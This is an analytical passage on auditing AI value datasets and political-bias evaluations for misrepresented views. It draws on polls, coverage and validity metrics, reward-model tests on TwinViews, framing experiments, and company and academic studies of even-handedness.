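In a Gallup poll from May 2025, 41% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats said the law should recognise marriages between same-sex couples as valid. In a Pew Research Center survey from April 2024, 57% of Republicans said abortion should be illegal in all or most cases, and 85% of Democrats said it should be legal in all or most cases. Pew's figures include people who lean towards a party. Both organisations repeat these questions regularly, so an auditor should look up the newest results.

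| Statement | Share from the poll | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Right: marriage is only between a man and a woman | At most 59% of Republicans | Ceiling |
| Left: the same rights for LGBTQ+ people | 88% of Democrats | Approximate floor |
| Right: abortion should be illegal | 57% of Republicans | Ceiling |
| Left: a right to choose an abortion | 85% of Democrats | Ceiling |

The first row is a ceiling because few people who think marriage is only for a man and a woman would want the law to recognise other marriages. The second is a floor because nearly all supporters of same-sex marriage will accept equal rights in general, and some opponents may too.

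Some of this asymmetry comes from real opinion. Republicans were divided on both issues while Democrats mostly agreed with one another, so no wording could make opposition to same-sex marriage a view that 88% of Republicans hold. But some of it comes from the wording. The two statements on LGBTQ+ rights address different questions. The left-leaning one is a general principle that doesn't mention marriage, and the right-leaning one takes a specific position on marriage. A person could accept both by believing that gay people deserve equal protection and that marriage is a separate matter.

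Another problem with the statement that abortion should be illegal is that it allows no exceptions. If it means illegal in every case, far fewer Republicans than Pew's 57% would agree with it. About 8% of all adults in the survey chose "illegal in all cases". If Republicans and people who lean Republican make up 45% of adults, then even if that 8% all came from this group, they would be only 18% of it (0.08 / 0.45). The left-leaning statement also has no limits, and some people who want abortion to be legal in most cases would reject an unrestricted right late in pregnancy.

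These low shares don't make the statements straw men. Opposition to same-sex marriage is a real and common view among Republicans, and "right-leaning" is a fair label for it, but it would be wrong to present it as what Republicans in general think. Two pairs also can't represent the whole dataset, and other examples that Fulay and colleagues print are more evenly matched. In one, the left wants more regulation of business to protect consumers and the right wants less to promote growth.

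### Statements that join two claims

Unlike the left-leaning statements, both right-leaning statements include a second claim. In one, it is that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values, and in the other, that abortion is the taking of a human life.

Suppose a share *a* of a group accepts the first claim and a share *b* accepts the second. The share that accepts both must lie between

max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*)

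The upper limit applies when everyone who accepts the less popular claim also accepts the other one. The lower limit applies when the two groups overlap as little as possible. If 59% accept one claim and 60% accept the other, the shares add up to 119%, so at least 19% must accept both.

The claim about traditional values is hard to match to a poll, because pollsters tend to ask about particular rights. The table therefore uses three invented shares for that claim, and the ceiling of 59% for the claim about marriage.

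| Accept that LGBTQ+ rights undermine traditional values | Fewest who could accept both | Most who could accept both |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0% | 30% |
| 60% | 19% | 59% |
| 90% | 49% | 59% |

Even without a poll on the second claim, the auditor knows that no more than 59% of Republicans can accept the whole statement. Adding a claim can never raise this ceiling, and it usually lowers the true share. Two claims on the same topic tend to attract the same people, so the true share is probably higher than the product of the shares that accept each claim, which would be the expected figure if the claims were unrelated.

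The same limits can show how well a statement represents the people who hold the position. Suppose 57% of Republicans think abortion should be illegal and 70% think it takes a human life (the second figure is invented). Between 27% and 57% of Republicans then accept both claims, which is between 47% and 100% of the Republicans who want abortion to be illegal. This range is too wide to show whether the added claim misrepresents them, so the auditor would have to ask them about each claim separately.

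Asking respondents about a statement that joins two claims would be less informative than asking about each claim separately. Someone who strongly agrees with the first claim may answer "agree" despite doubts about the second, and someone else may reject the statement because of a single word. The limits apply to the number of people who accept both claims, which may differ from the number who say they agree with the joined statement.

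### What surveys leave out

Survey questions are often written by outsiders too, because few researchers hold every position they ask about. A survey is still a useful second source of evidence, but it isn't a neutral record of what people think.

A survey's answer options can change how it classifies a person. Someone who would allow abortion only after rape would probably choose "illegal in most cases" in Pew's question. Gallup asks whether abortion should be legal under any circumstances, legal only under certain circumstances or illegal in all circumstances, so the same person would have to choose "legal only under certain circumstances". An auditor would therefore count this person as believing that abortion should be illegal if they used Pew's question, but not if they used Gallup's.

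Wu and Bodhwani list other reasons to treat survey results as estimates, including the order of the answers, the weighting of respondents and the date. Translation can also create apparent differences of opinion between countries. They recommend repeating an analysis with other plausible weights or groupings to see whether the conclusion changes.

Polls are less precise for small groups. If a poll of 1,000 adults includes 300 Republicans and 41% of them support same-sex marriage, the margin of error for that figure is about 6 percentage points either way. If only 30 of those Republicans are under 30 years old, the margin for young Republicans is about 18 points. An auditor checking a statement labelled "young conservatives" may find that no ordinary poll includes enough of them.

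The most serious limit of closed questions for checking a value dataset is that they record positions but not reasons. The Gallup question can show how many Republicans oppose same-sex marriage, but not whether their reason is scripture, tradition, worry about children or something else. Wu and Bodhwani similarly argue that a model may match how often people give each answer without capturing their reasons for giving it. An auditor who wants to check the reasons in a dataset needs people's explanations in their own words.

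### Coverage and validity

Once an auditor has a list of the views that people really hold, it is possible to judge the dataset as a whole by its coverage and validity. In the formulas that Wu and Bodhwani give, O_H is the set of views that people support, and O_M is the set of views in the dataset:

Coverage = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_H|

Validity = |O_M ∩ O_H| / |O_M|

The vertical bars mean the number of views in a set, and O_M ∩ O_H contains the views that appear in both sets. Suppose supporters of the death penalty have five reasons for their position: just punishment, deterrence, keeping murderers off the streets, relief for victims' families and cost. The table shows four possible datasets.

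| Reasons in the dataset | Validity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Cost only | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Cost, and one reason that nobody holds | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| All five | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| All five, and three that nobody holds | 5/8 = 0.63 | 5/5 = 1.00 |

The first row is a weak man. Some supporters do give cost as a reason, so validity is perfect, and the only sign of the problem is low coverage. The second row adds a hollow man, which lowers validity. The last row shows why Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to report the two measures together. A dataset builder could raise coverage just by adding more views, including invented ones.

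They also recommend removing duplicates before counting. If a dataset has nine wordings of the same view about cost and one hollow man, 90% of its statements are valid but only half of its views are.

Removing duplicates can hide a weak man, however. Take the dataset of 80 statements in which 60 are about saving money, and suppose the other 20 are divided equally among the other four reasons. Coverage and validity are both 1, although three-quarters of the statements give a reason that may matter to few supporters. To catch this, the auditor has to compare how often each reason appears with how many people give it. One measure is the *total variation distance*:

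TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

Here *P*(*y*) is the share of the dataset's statements that give reason *y*, and *Q*(*y*) is the share of supporters for whom it is the main reason. The distance is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the true shares are 50% for just punishment, 20% for deterrence, 15% for keeping murderers off the streets, 10% for families and 5% for cost, the distance is 0.70. This means 70% of the statements would have to give a different reason to match real opinion.

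Coverage is still needed alongside this measure. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group whose answers divide 70%, 20% and 10%, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, but the prediction omits a view that one person in ten holds.

#### How finely to divide the views

Coverage depends on what counts as one view. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) compares book reviews by people with reviews by language models. It measures how many of the topics that people raised also appear in the models' reviews. Gemini 2.5 reached 98% when it wrote as different personas, and GPT-4.1 reached 63%. All the models covered a considerably smaller share of people's whole perspectives.

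A dataset could look complete in the same way. If the auditor's list has only the entry "families", a statement that victims' families deserve revenge would satisfy it, and so would a statement that they deserve an end to years of hearings. A supporter may hold one of these views and reject the other. An auditor should therefore divide the list finely enough that a person could accept one entry and reject another, and publish the list with the scores.

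#### A measured case of low coverage and high validity

Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, found the first row's pattern in creative writing. They gave five open-weight models three tasks: thinking of unusual uses for objects, listing words with unrelated meanings, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They turned each text into an embedding and counted a person's text as covered if at least one of the model's texts was close enough to it. They measured the equivalent of validity as the share of the model's texts that were close to at least one person's text.

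They also compared the people with a second group of people, which gave them a baseline.

| Task | Models: validity | Models: coverage | Other people: validity | Other people: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for objects | 0.94 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Unrelated words | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fan fiction | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.89 |

The models had higher validity than people. About one in ten of the second group's texts was unlike anything in the first group, because real people sometimes write things that nobody else in the sample would. The models mostly wrote texts similar to common human ones and missed the unusual ones. Making their word choices more random raised coverage but lowered validity, and combining several models' output brought diminishing gains.

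The tasks don't involve contested values, and closeness between embeddings is a rough substitute for shared opinion, since a sentence for the death penalty and one against it might well be close together. But the baseline is worth copying, because a second sample of holders won't cover every view in the first. An auditor should therefore compare a dataset's coverage with that of an equal number of holder-written statements, rather than with 1.

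### Asking people whether their own view is there

OvertonBench, the benchmark by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, measures coverage by asking the people who hold each view. Of its 60 questions, 15 are political and 45 come from PRISM and concern subjects such as work, religion and family. Each participant received three questions, wrote 75 to 300 characters on each, rated how well the eight models' answers represented their perspective, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully"), and voted on at least ten statements by other participants.

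An algorithm used the votes to group people who agreed and disagreed with the same statements, so the researchers didn't have to decide in advance what the viewpoints were. They counted a viewpoint as covered if the people in that group rated the answer at least 4 on average. A model's score is its average coverage over all the questions.

| | Every viewpoint counts equally | Viewpoints weighted by number of people |
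|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| An answer that covers only one viewpoint | 0.17 | 0.52 (the largest viewpoint) |
| Best of the eight answers for each viewpoint | 0.69 | 0.77 |

Individual models scored between 0.35 and 0.41 when every viewpoint counted equally. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by size, only DeepSeek V3 scored higher than a hypothetical answer that satisfied just the largest group. Even choosing the best of the eight answers for each viewpoint left almost a third of viewpoints uncovered.

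These scores don't mean that the models failed to mention 61% of viewpoints. A group's average can fall below 4 even when most of its members feel represented. If six people give a 5 and four give a 2, the average is 3.8. A person may also give a low rating to an answer that states their view accurately but also includes several they reject. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this second problem in its version of the benchmark. A language model predicts the ratings and is instructed to judge whether an answer contains at least one perspective that matches the person's view, instead of whether the whole answer represents that person.

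An auditor could show supporters of the death penalty all the dataset's statements in favour of it and ask, "Does at least one of these express your view?" Supporters who answer no could then write what is missing. This is a better question for a dataset than whether they agree with every statement, because nobody would expect a supporter to agree with all 80.

The list of viewpoints is uncertain because only about 60 people answered each question. A viewpoint held by 5% of participants, such as the mixed position on gun control, comes from about three people. If 2% of the population holds a view, the chance that none of 60 randomly chosen people holds it is 0.98⁶⁰, or 30%. So although low coverage in OvertonBench is good evidence that answers leave out views, high coverage wouldn't show that they include the views of small minorities.

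Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared their scores with another study's ratings of political slant, using the seven models and 15 questions that both studies included. Models that people saw as more neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints (*r* = −0.41), though seven models are too few to establish a trend. The researchers suggest, plausibly, that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out the views of people on either side. A dataset of mild statements could seem fair for the same reason.

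#### Whether a model can replace the participants

Large studies like this are expensive, so the researchers tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could predict a participant's ratings from their written view and their ratings of other answers to the same question. On the five-point scale, its predictions were off by 0.66 points on average, compared with 0.70 when the average of the participant's other ratings was used as the prediction.

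Poole-Dayan and colleagues report a correlation of 0.88 between the models' rankings based on people's ratings and those that used Gemini's predictions. But this figure is an average over tests that each replaced one model's human ratings with predictions and kept the human ratings for the other seven. When all eight models are ranked by the predicted scores printed in the paper, the correlation with the human ranking is only 0.26. The largest error concerns Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which ranked seventh on people's ratings and first on Gemini's predictions. The researchers recommend the automatic version for early comparisons, not as a replacement for people. Even that use would be risky for an auditor, who has only one dataset to judge and no human ratings of it.

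### Collecting opinions from real discussions

*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues, 2026) used opinions that people had already posted, rather than responses written for a study, where researchers choose the question and the format. The opinions came from about 1,200 discussions on three Reddit forums: one about economics, one about politics, and one where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong.

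Their method, PluralEval, has four steps:

1. A language model breaks each comment into single opinions.
2. An algorithm groups opinions that make the same point.
3. A model summarises each group as one viewpoint.
4. Another model checks which of these viewpoints appear in an AI system's answers.

The main scores are recall (coverage) and precision (validity). Mundada and colleagues found that coverage fell when the user revealed a belief, because the models left out opposing views. Revealing a belief also affected the models' judgment of what other people think. In one test, GPT-4.1 had to pick which of two viewpoints had received more votes on the forum about personal conflicts. It was right 77.4% of the time when the user expressed no opinion and 71.2% when the user expressed one.

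An auditor can check a dataset the same way, replacing the AI system's answers with the dataset's statements. This has an advantage over a survey because the comments include reasons and aren't limited to options the researchers wrote. It also costs much less than recruiting people who hold the views.

The last step, in which a model decides whether an answer expresses a viewpoint, is the weakest. Two people checked 100 of these decisions, and the model agreed with them 80% of the time. In most of its errors, the model accepted an opinion that was on the same topic but subtly different. Mundada and colleagues argue that this affects all the systems they tested, so comparisons between them are still fair. That is reasonable for ranking systems, but an auditor needs to know how much a particular dataset covers. The 100 decisions were balanced between matches and non-matches. If all 20 errors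 were false matches, then 20 of the 50 matches were wrong, and a coverage of 0.50 could be about 0.30.

Lenient matching is especially harmful when the aim is to find strawmanning, because a straw man is on the same topic as the real view and differs from it in a way that a careless reader could miss. "The state should execute everyone who kills another person" might well pass as a match for a comment that supports executing some murderers. An auditor should have people who hold the views check a sample of the matches.

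Reddit's users aren't typical of the population either. One of the paper's reviewers pointed out that they are disproportionately male, and the researchers agreed to describe the results as specific to the platform. Commenters can also be joking, provoking others, or arguing for positions they don't hold. A list of opinions from Reddit is better for finding reasons that a dataset has missed than for proving that nobody holds a view.

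### Views that no option expresses

These comparisons depend on people having a chance to express their view. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when they don't have that chance. The project produced Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 choices between AI answers.

The researchers first surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as requests for help with writing or travel, and chose the best of four answers. One was a model's ordinary answer. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with two at opposite ends of a scale and one in between. The main analysis used two scales from research on the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional and religious values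 to secular ones, and the second from an emphasis on economic and physical security to an emphasis on self-expression.

People varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models and used GPT-4o to place the models' answers on the two scales. When the models answered in English, nearly all their scores were at the secular and self-expressive ends.

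These scores matched the preferences of only 41% of people. To calculate this figure, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest score of any model on each scale, then counted the people who were at or above both. The other 59% preferred answers more traditional, or more concerned with security, than any model's. Many of these people were probably close to the middle, because most preferences lay there, so the figure doesn't mean that 59% hold strongly traditional values. The models' answers in French, Italian and Portuguese leaned the same way but less strongly, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi.

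Developers usually collect preferences by generating a few answers with a model and asking people to choose among them. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets included an answer with traditional values, and 30% included one that emphasised security. In the 85% of sets without a traditional answer, someone who always prefers one would have to choose an answer with different values, and the dataset would record that choice as their preference.

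Recruiting more varied people can't solve this. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people would want an answer that refers to their faith, but if every option is secular, a religious rater and an atheist may choose the same one. They would then appear to agree in the data. PRISM's participants were varied, but the researchers found that standard training methods still couldn't learn preferences along these two scales from its data, because the rated answers were too similar.

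When the researchers asked one model to write four answers at once that represented diverse values, the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with one that emphasised security rose to 53%. This gives people more to choose from, but a model still writes the traditional answers, and wider coverage doesn't show that people with traditional values would accept the wording.

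In both a fixed-answer survey and an endorsement test, people can respond only to the statements they are shown. If those statements are all about cost, a holder of the view can't endorse one about just punishment, and high approval may hide that the most important reason is missing. Wu and Bodhwani point out that reweighting the data later can't repair this, because it changes how much each view counts but can't add one that nobody had the chance to express.

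An auditor should therefore ask holders for their own view before showing them any statements. In an ideological Turing test, the writers of the baseline statements have already done this, so their statements can also serve as the list of real views for measuring coverage. If a share *s* of holders would give a certain reason, the number of randomly chosen holders needed for a 95% chance of hearing it at least once is

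*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *s*)

To have a 95% chance of including at least one person who would give a reason that 10% of holders would give, a survey needs a random sample of 29 holders. It needs 59 for a reason that 5% would give, and 149 for one that 2% would give.

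## How misrepresented views change the results built on them

An AI model tested on written views may score one side's statements lower because they represent that side's views less faithfully. Researchers usually conclude from such a result that the model is biased, but they can't tell from the scores alone whether the model or the statements caused it.

### Reward models and the TwinViews statements

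Fulay and colleagues tested three publicly available reward models trained on human preferences on the TwinViews statements. All three gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average.

The researchers then trained their own reward models to prefer true statements to false ones, using four datasets and three model sizes. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the left-leaning statements again scored higher. This surprised the researchers because the training data contained almost no political content.

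They used a regression to compare topics:

reward = model effect + topic effect + *β* × right + *δ*(topic) × right + error

The variable "right" is 1 for a right-leaning statement and 0 for a left-leaning one, so the gap on a topic is *β* + *δ*(topic). A negative gap favours the left. The published *β* is −0.516 (standard error 0.139) for the models trained on preferences and −0.050 (standard error 0.014) for those trained on facts. If the topics are coded in the usual way, *β* is the gap for one reference topic that has no row in the published results, so *β* probably isn't the average gap across topics. The table gives *β* + *δ*(topic) for six of the topics.

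| Topic | Models trained on preferences | Models trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Animal rights | −1.36 | −0.01 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Immigration | −0.35 | −0.10 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

Reward scores have no natural unit, so the gaps in one column can't be compared with those in the other. Within each column, the gaps differ greatly by topic, and on taxation both kinds of model scored right-leaning views higher.

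#### Biased models or uneven statements

One explanation is that the reward models favour left-wing positions on most topics. Another is that GPT-3.5, which wrote the statements, expressed right-wing positions less acceptably. For example, the right-leaning statements on marriage and abortion each add a second claim, and the one on public transport gives no reason. A reward model might give low scores to harsh or unsupported statements from either side.

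Both explanations could be partly true. Let *A*(R) be the share of right-wing holders who accept the right-leaning statements, *A*(L) the equivalent share for the left, and *γ* the increase in reward that goes with greater acceptability. Then

measured gap = gap due to positions + *γ* × [*A*(R) − *A*(L)]

Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of holders on the right and 85% on the left accept their side's statements, and that *γ* is 1.2. The wording then contributes 1.2 × (0.60 − 0.85) = −0.30 to the measured gap. If that gap is −0.50, only −0.20 of it comes from the positions. But if GPT-3.5 made the right-leaning statements unusually mild and agreeable, the wording would hide some of the models' bias. Nobody has asked holders about the statements, so the direction of this error is unknown.

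Accuracy could also contribute to the left-leaning gap on some topics. A left-leaning statement about the climate may be closer to the scientific evidence, in which case a model trained to prefer facts should favour it. Accuracy can't be the whole explanation, because the models trained on facts had their largest gap on labour unions, where the disagreement is mostly about values.

#### What the controls can rule out

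Fulay and colleagues found little political content in the factual training data, about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it. This makes it less likely that the models learned a political leaning directly from those facts, but it doesn't change the wording of TwinViews.

They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning statements might share stylistic features, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a simple classifier on the same facts, using only sequences of up to three words. If such features caused the gap, this classifier should also have favoured the left. It did so for the collection of facts generated by language models, but showed no clear relationship for the other three.

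That is reasonable evidence against the simplest style-based explanation, but short word sequences are a poor measure of tone, and they can't show that a statement lacks a reason or makes a claim its supposed holders reject. The control also applies only to the models trained on facts, while the models trained on preferences had the larger coefficient. TwinViews contains many differently worded statements on the same topics, which should average out accidental differences in wording but not consistent ones.

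A better test would change the statements and keep the reward models the same. Researchers could run an endorsement test on the TwinViews statements and on a set written by people who hold the views, then select pairs whose statements are similar in length and equally acceptable to their own sides. If the gap disappeared with the new pairs, the TwinViews wording would be the likely cause. If it remained, the models would be favouring either the left's positions or the way people on the left express them. Either preference would put a conservative who writes naturally at a disadvantage in practice.

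Fulay and colleagues showed that these reward models score the left-leaning statements in TwinViews higher than the right-leaning ones. The claim that the models prefer left-wing views is an inference from those scores, and the published controls don't establish how much of the gap such a preference explains.

### How a few words can reverse an answer

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested ten language models on ten contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. It used pairs of questions that differed only in the terms that opposing sides use, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants", which makes the effect of wording easier to isolate. It then placed each answer on a five-point scale of political stance.

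In some pairs, the model supported one side of the issue when the question used one term and the opposite side when it used the other. The table shows how often this happened.

| Models | Multiple-choice answers | Written answers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven open-weight models | 24.0% | 9.8% | 16.9% |
| Three closed models | 7.3% | 1.2% | 4.2% |

The average for closed models is not typical of any of them. GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9% of the multiple-choice pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9%. The figure for the open-weight models' written answers is uncertain because it depends on which language model judged the side each answer supported. It ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% across three judges.

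All ten models moved, on average, towards the side whose terms the question used. The average difference between the two versions was 0.74 points, largest on the war in Gaza (1.10) and gun control (1.01) and smallest on immigration (0.28). Random variation may explain some reversals, since models sometimes give contradictory answers to the same question, but it can't explain this consistent shift.

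The paired terms are not exact synonyms. "Illegal immigrants" describes the people as having broken the law, so a model that answers differently may be responding to a real difference in meaning. This weakens the case for calling the models irrational. The wording is still a problem for dataset builders, because a model may react differently to a statement if its writer uses a term that people who hold the view wouldn't use.

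Suppose a liberal crowd worker writes the conservative view as "Undocumented migrants should return home before applying to stay." Many conservatives would say "illegal immigrants" instead. If the model agrees more readily with the liberal's version, it will seem more sympathetic to the conservative view than it would if a conservative had written the statement. The polite misrepresentation would then hide a bias against conservatives. The experiment shows that the choice of terms can change answers, but it used questions rather than statements from a value dataset, so the size of the error in such a dataset is unknown.

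#### Reasons attached to a position

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also changed the assumptions behind a question. One version might mention immigration's pressure on public services and another its contribution to economic growth. These changes had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. This comparison is less controlled because the two versions were written separately, and the model's answers may reflect the stated assumption rather than a different position on the policy.

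The same ambiguity affects any statement that combines a position with a reason. If a model rejects "Abortion should be illegal because it takes a human life", the policy, the reason or both may have caused the rejection. A dataset writer who gives one side a reason that people on that side rarely use could therefore change the model's score without changing the position.

Similar errors on both sides wouldn't necessarily cancel out. Across both kinds of change, wording that favoured the side the researchers had labelled "pro" moved answers 0.74 points from the models' answers to ordinary survey questions, compared with 0.23 points for wording that favoured the other side. The researchers suggest that the difference may depend on where a model starts, but they couldn't test this with their experiment.

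### How AI companies test for political bias

AI companies have commercial and political reasons to measure bias. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* describes an order by President Trump requiring companies that do business with the US government to offer chatbots free of political bias. Political bias has no agreed definition, as Anthropic acknowledges, so each company has had to choose what to measure.

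In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants Claude to pass the ideological Turing test by describing each side's views in a way that people on that side would accept as their own. The post also introduces a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing perspectives, such as an essay in favour of Democratic health care policy and one in favour of Republican policy.

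Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on three criteria. The main one, even-handedness, compares the answers' depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model would do badly if it wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other. The other two are whether the answers acknowledge opposing views and whether the model refuses the request.

In November 2025, even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September, reports 98.3% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 94.9% for the earlier Mythos 5 on the same set of pairs. Both were tested without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own chatbot.

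In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site also ran its own test, in which a judge from another company rated Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 even-handed on 34 to 36 of 36 pairs of mirrored prompts. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate from about 81% to 99%, so the test is too small to confirm Anthropic's figure.

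#### Why a high score doesn't show recognition

The even-handedness score helps detect unequal effort, but it doesn't measure whether Claude passes an ideological Turing test. Suppose a model writes two equally detailed essays on health care, a Republican one entirely about reducing government spending and a Democratic one entirely about reducing insurers' profits. Both cite good evidence, so a grader could reasonably call them even-handed. But Republicans who care most about choosing their own doctor, and Democrats who see health care as a right, might not recognise their reasons in either essay.

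A model that produced a weak man for each side could therefore get a perfect score. Claude's essays may be faithful to both sides, but the test doesn't include Democrats' or Republicans' judgments of whether they are.

Anthropic says it used a model as the grader partly because its earlier manual version would have taken far too much work to apply to thousands of prompts, and partly because models grade more consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of the pairs and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar test agreed with each other on 85%.

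These are good reasons for a test that developers need to repeat with every new model. But consistent judgments can be inaccurate, as when Democrats and Independents agreed with each other about what offends Republicans and were wrong. People may also disagree because their politics lead them to notice different faults, and a test of representation should keep that information. Anthropic does not report the human graders' politics.

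The model graders didn't always apply the same standard either. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a check on 250 prompts, in which the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted pairs in which one answer only said the issue was complex, or one side's case was clearly more persuasive, while Claude rated those pairs as uneven. Neither grader's ratings show how people who hold the views would judge the answers.

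#### Whether the test questions are equally charged

In an October 2025 test, OpenAI used GPT-5 Thinking to grade models' answers to its politically slanted questions for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side selectively and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors.

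OpenAI wanted open-ended questions that resemble real use, because multiple-choice tests of political opinion cover little of what people ask a chatbot. An automatic grader lets the company track each kind of bias over time. OpenAI checked the grader against sample answers written to illustrate its own standard of objectivity. That check can show that the grader follows the standard, but not that liberals and conservatives consider the answers fair.

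OpenAI found that strongly charged liberal questions made its models less objective than strongly charged conservative ones did. This may be because the models defer more to liberals, but the liberal questions may also be more charged. In one example about the border, the liberal question refers to "racist border militarization" and dying children, while the conservative one says the country is being invaded and asks about using the military. It's hard to say whether the two are equally charged.

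OpenAI could distinguish these explanations by asking liberals and conservatives how likely they would be to ask each question and how extreme it sounds to them, then comparing the models' scores on questions with similar ratings. OpenAI describes no such check, so a greater tendency to defer to liberals is only one possible reason for the observed difference in scores.

### Studies that asked people about the answers

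Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study, done outside the companies, in which the political economist Andrew Hall and two co-authors collected about 180,000 assessments from 10,007 Americans. Participants compared answers by 24 language models on 30 political topics and judged which party the answers favoured. They saw nearly all the models as leaning left, and many Democrats agreed. When the researchers instructed models to be more neutral, people perceived less slant.

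Hall and his colleagues also found that language models were poor at predicting whether people would see another model's answer as biased. This is direct evidence against assuming that model graders can replace human judges, although the company tests use different instructions and define bias differently. Ratings of perceived slant also don't measure whether people recognise their own views in an answer. An answer that omits both sides' main reasons could seem neutral, and a faithful statement of a conservative view should seem to favour Republicans.

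Stray and colleagues came closer to testing recognition in May 2026 by grouping participants by their position on each issue and asking whether they approved of an answer. Five models gave their ordinary answers to questions adapted from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a paragraph for each side. Participants rated each answer using seven questions, producing 208,152 ratings.

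The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"), where 0.75 means "agree".

| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, ordinary | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, ordinary | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Grok 4.1, ordinary | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Llama Maverick, ordinary | 0.59 | 0.70 |
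| GPT-5.4, conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.4, liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok's answers show why equal approval from both sides isn't enough. The two sides approved of them almost equally, but both usually approved of other answers more. On 19 of the 20 issues, at least one other answer had higher approval from one side and no lower approval from the other.

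The one-sided answers come closest here to an endorsement test of model-written views. Conservatives approved of GPT-5.4's conservative answers about as much as liberals approved of its liberal ones (0.74 and 0.75). This is good evidence that a recent model doesn't always represent conservatives worse than liberals. It also suggests that GPT-5.4's ordinary answers lean liberal for some reason other than an inability to state the conservative case.

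However, there was no baseline of answers written by people on each side. If conservatives would have given a real conservative's answer 0.75, the model did very well, but if they would have given it 0.90, the model left out something important. The results also don't show that TwinViews represents each side accurately, because its statements came from a much older model with a much less specific prompt.

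#### Approval can hide the reason for a rating

Asking people about misrepresentation doesn't necessarily reveal it. Stray and colleagues asked participants about fairness, bias and whether the answer included their view, but the responses were strongly correlated. Participants may have been rating how much they liked the answer overall, whichever question they read.

People can also reject an answer that represents them accurately. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percentage points when GPT-5.4 gave a balanced answer instead of a conservative one. The researchers attribute large losses like this to people objecting to the other side being included at all. One participant wrote of a balanced answer on school vouchers that there were no two sides, because supporters of vouchers were wrong. Across all issues, fairness ratings fell by no more than 2 percentage points, so the results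 depended heavily on whether people were asked if they approved of the answer or if it was fair.

Participants' comments can help explain a low rating. Some complained about generic talking points or said that the model had ignored their concerns, which could point to misrepresentation. Another objected to the model's verdict, because Claude had called a view on birthright citizenship "deeply difficult to defend". An auditor would need to separate these two kinds of complaint before using low ratings as evidence of strawmanning.

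Stray and colleagues criticise the companies' tests for not using human evaluations and for being opaque. The first criticism applies to the main results of both tests, but the second is too broad, since Anthropic published its prompts and grading instructions. Other researchers could therefore show the same pairs of answers to people on each side. Comparing their judgments with the model's grades would show whether even-handedness predicts whether people recognise their own views in the answers.

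### Biographies in tests of sycophancy

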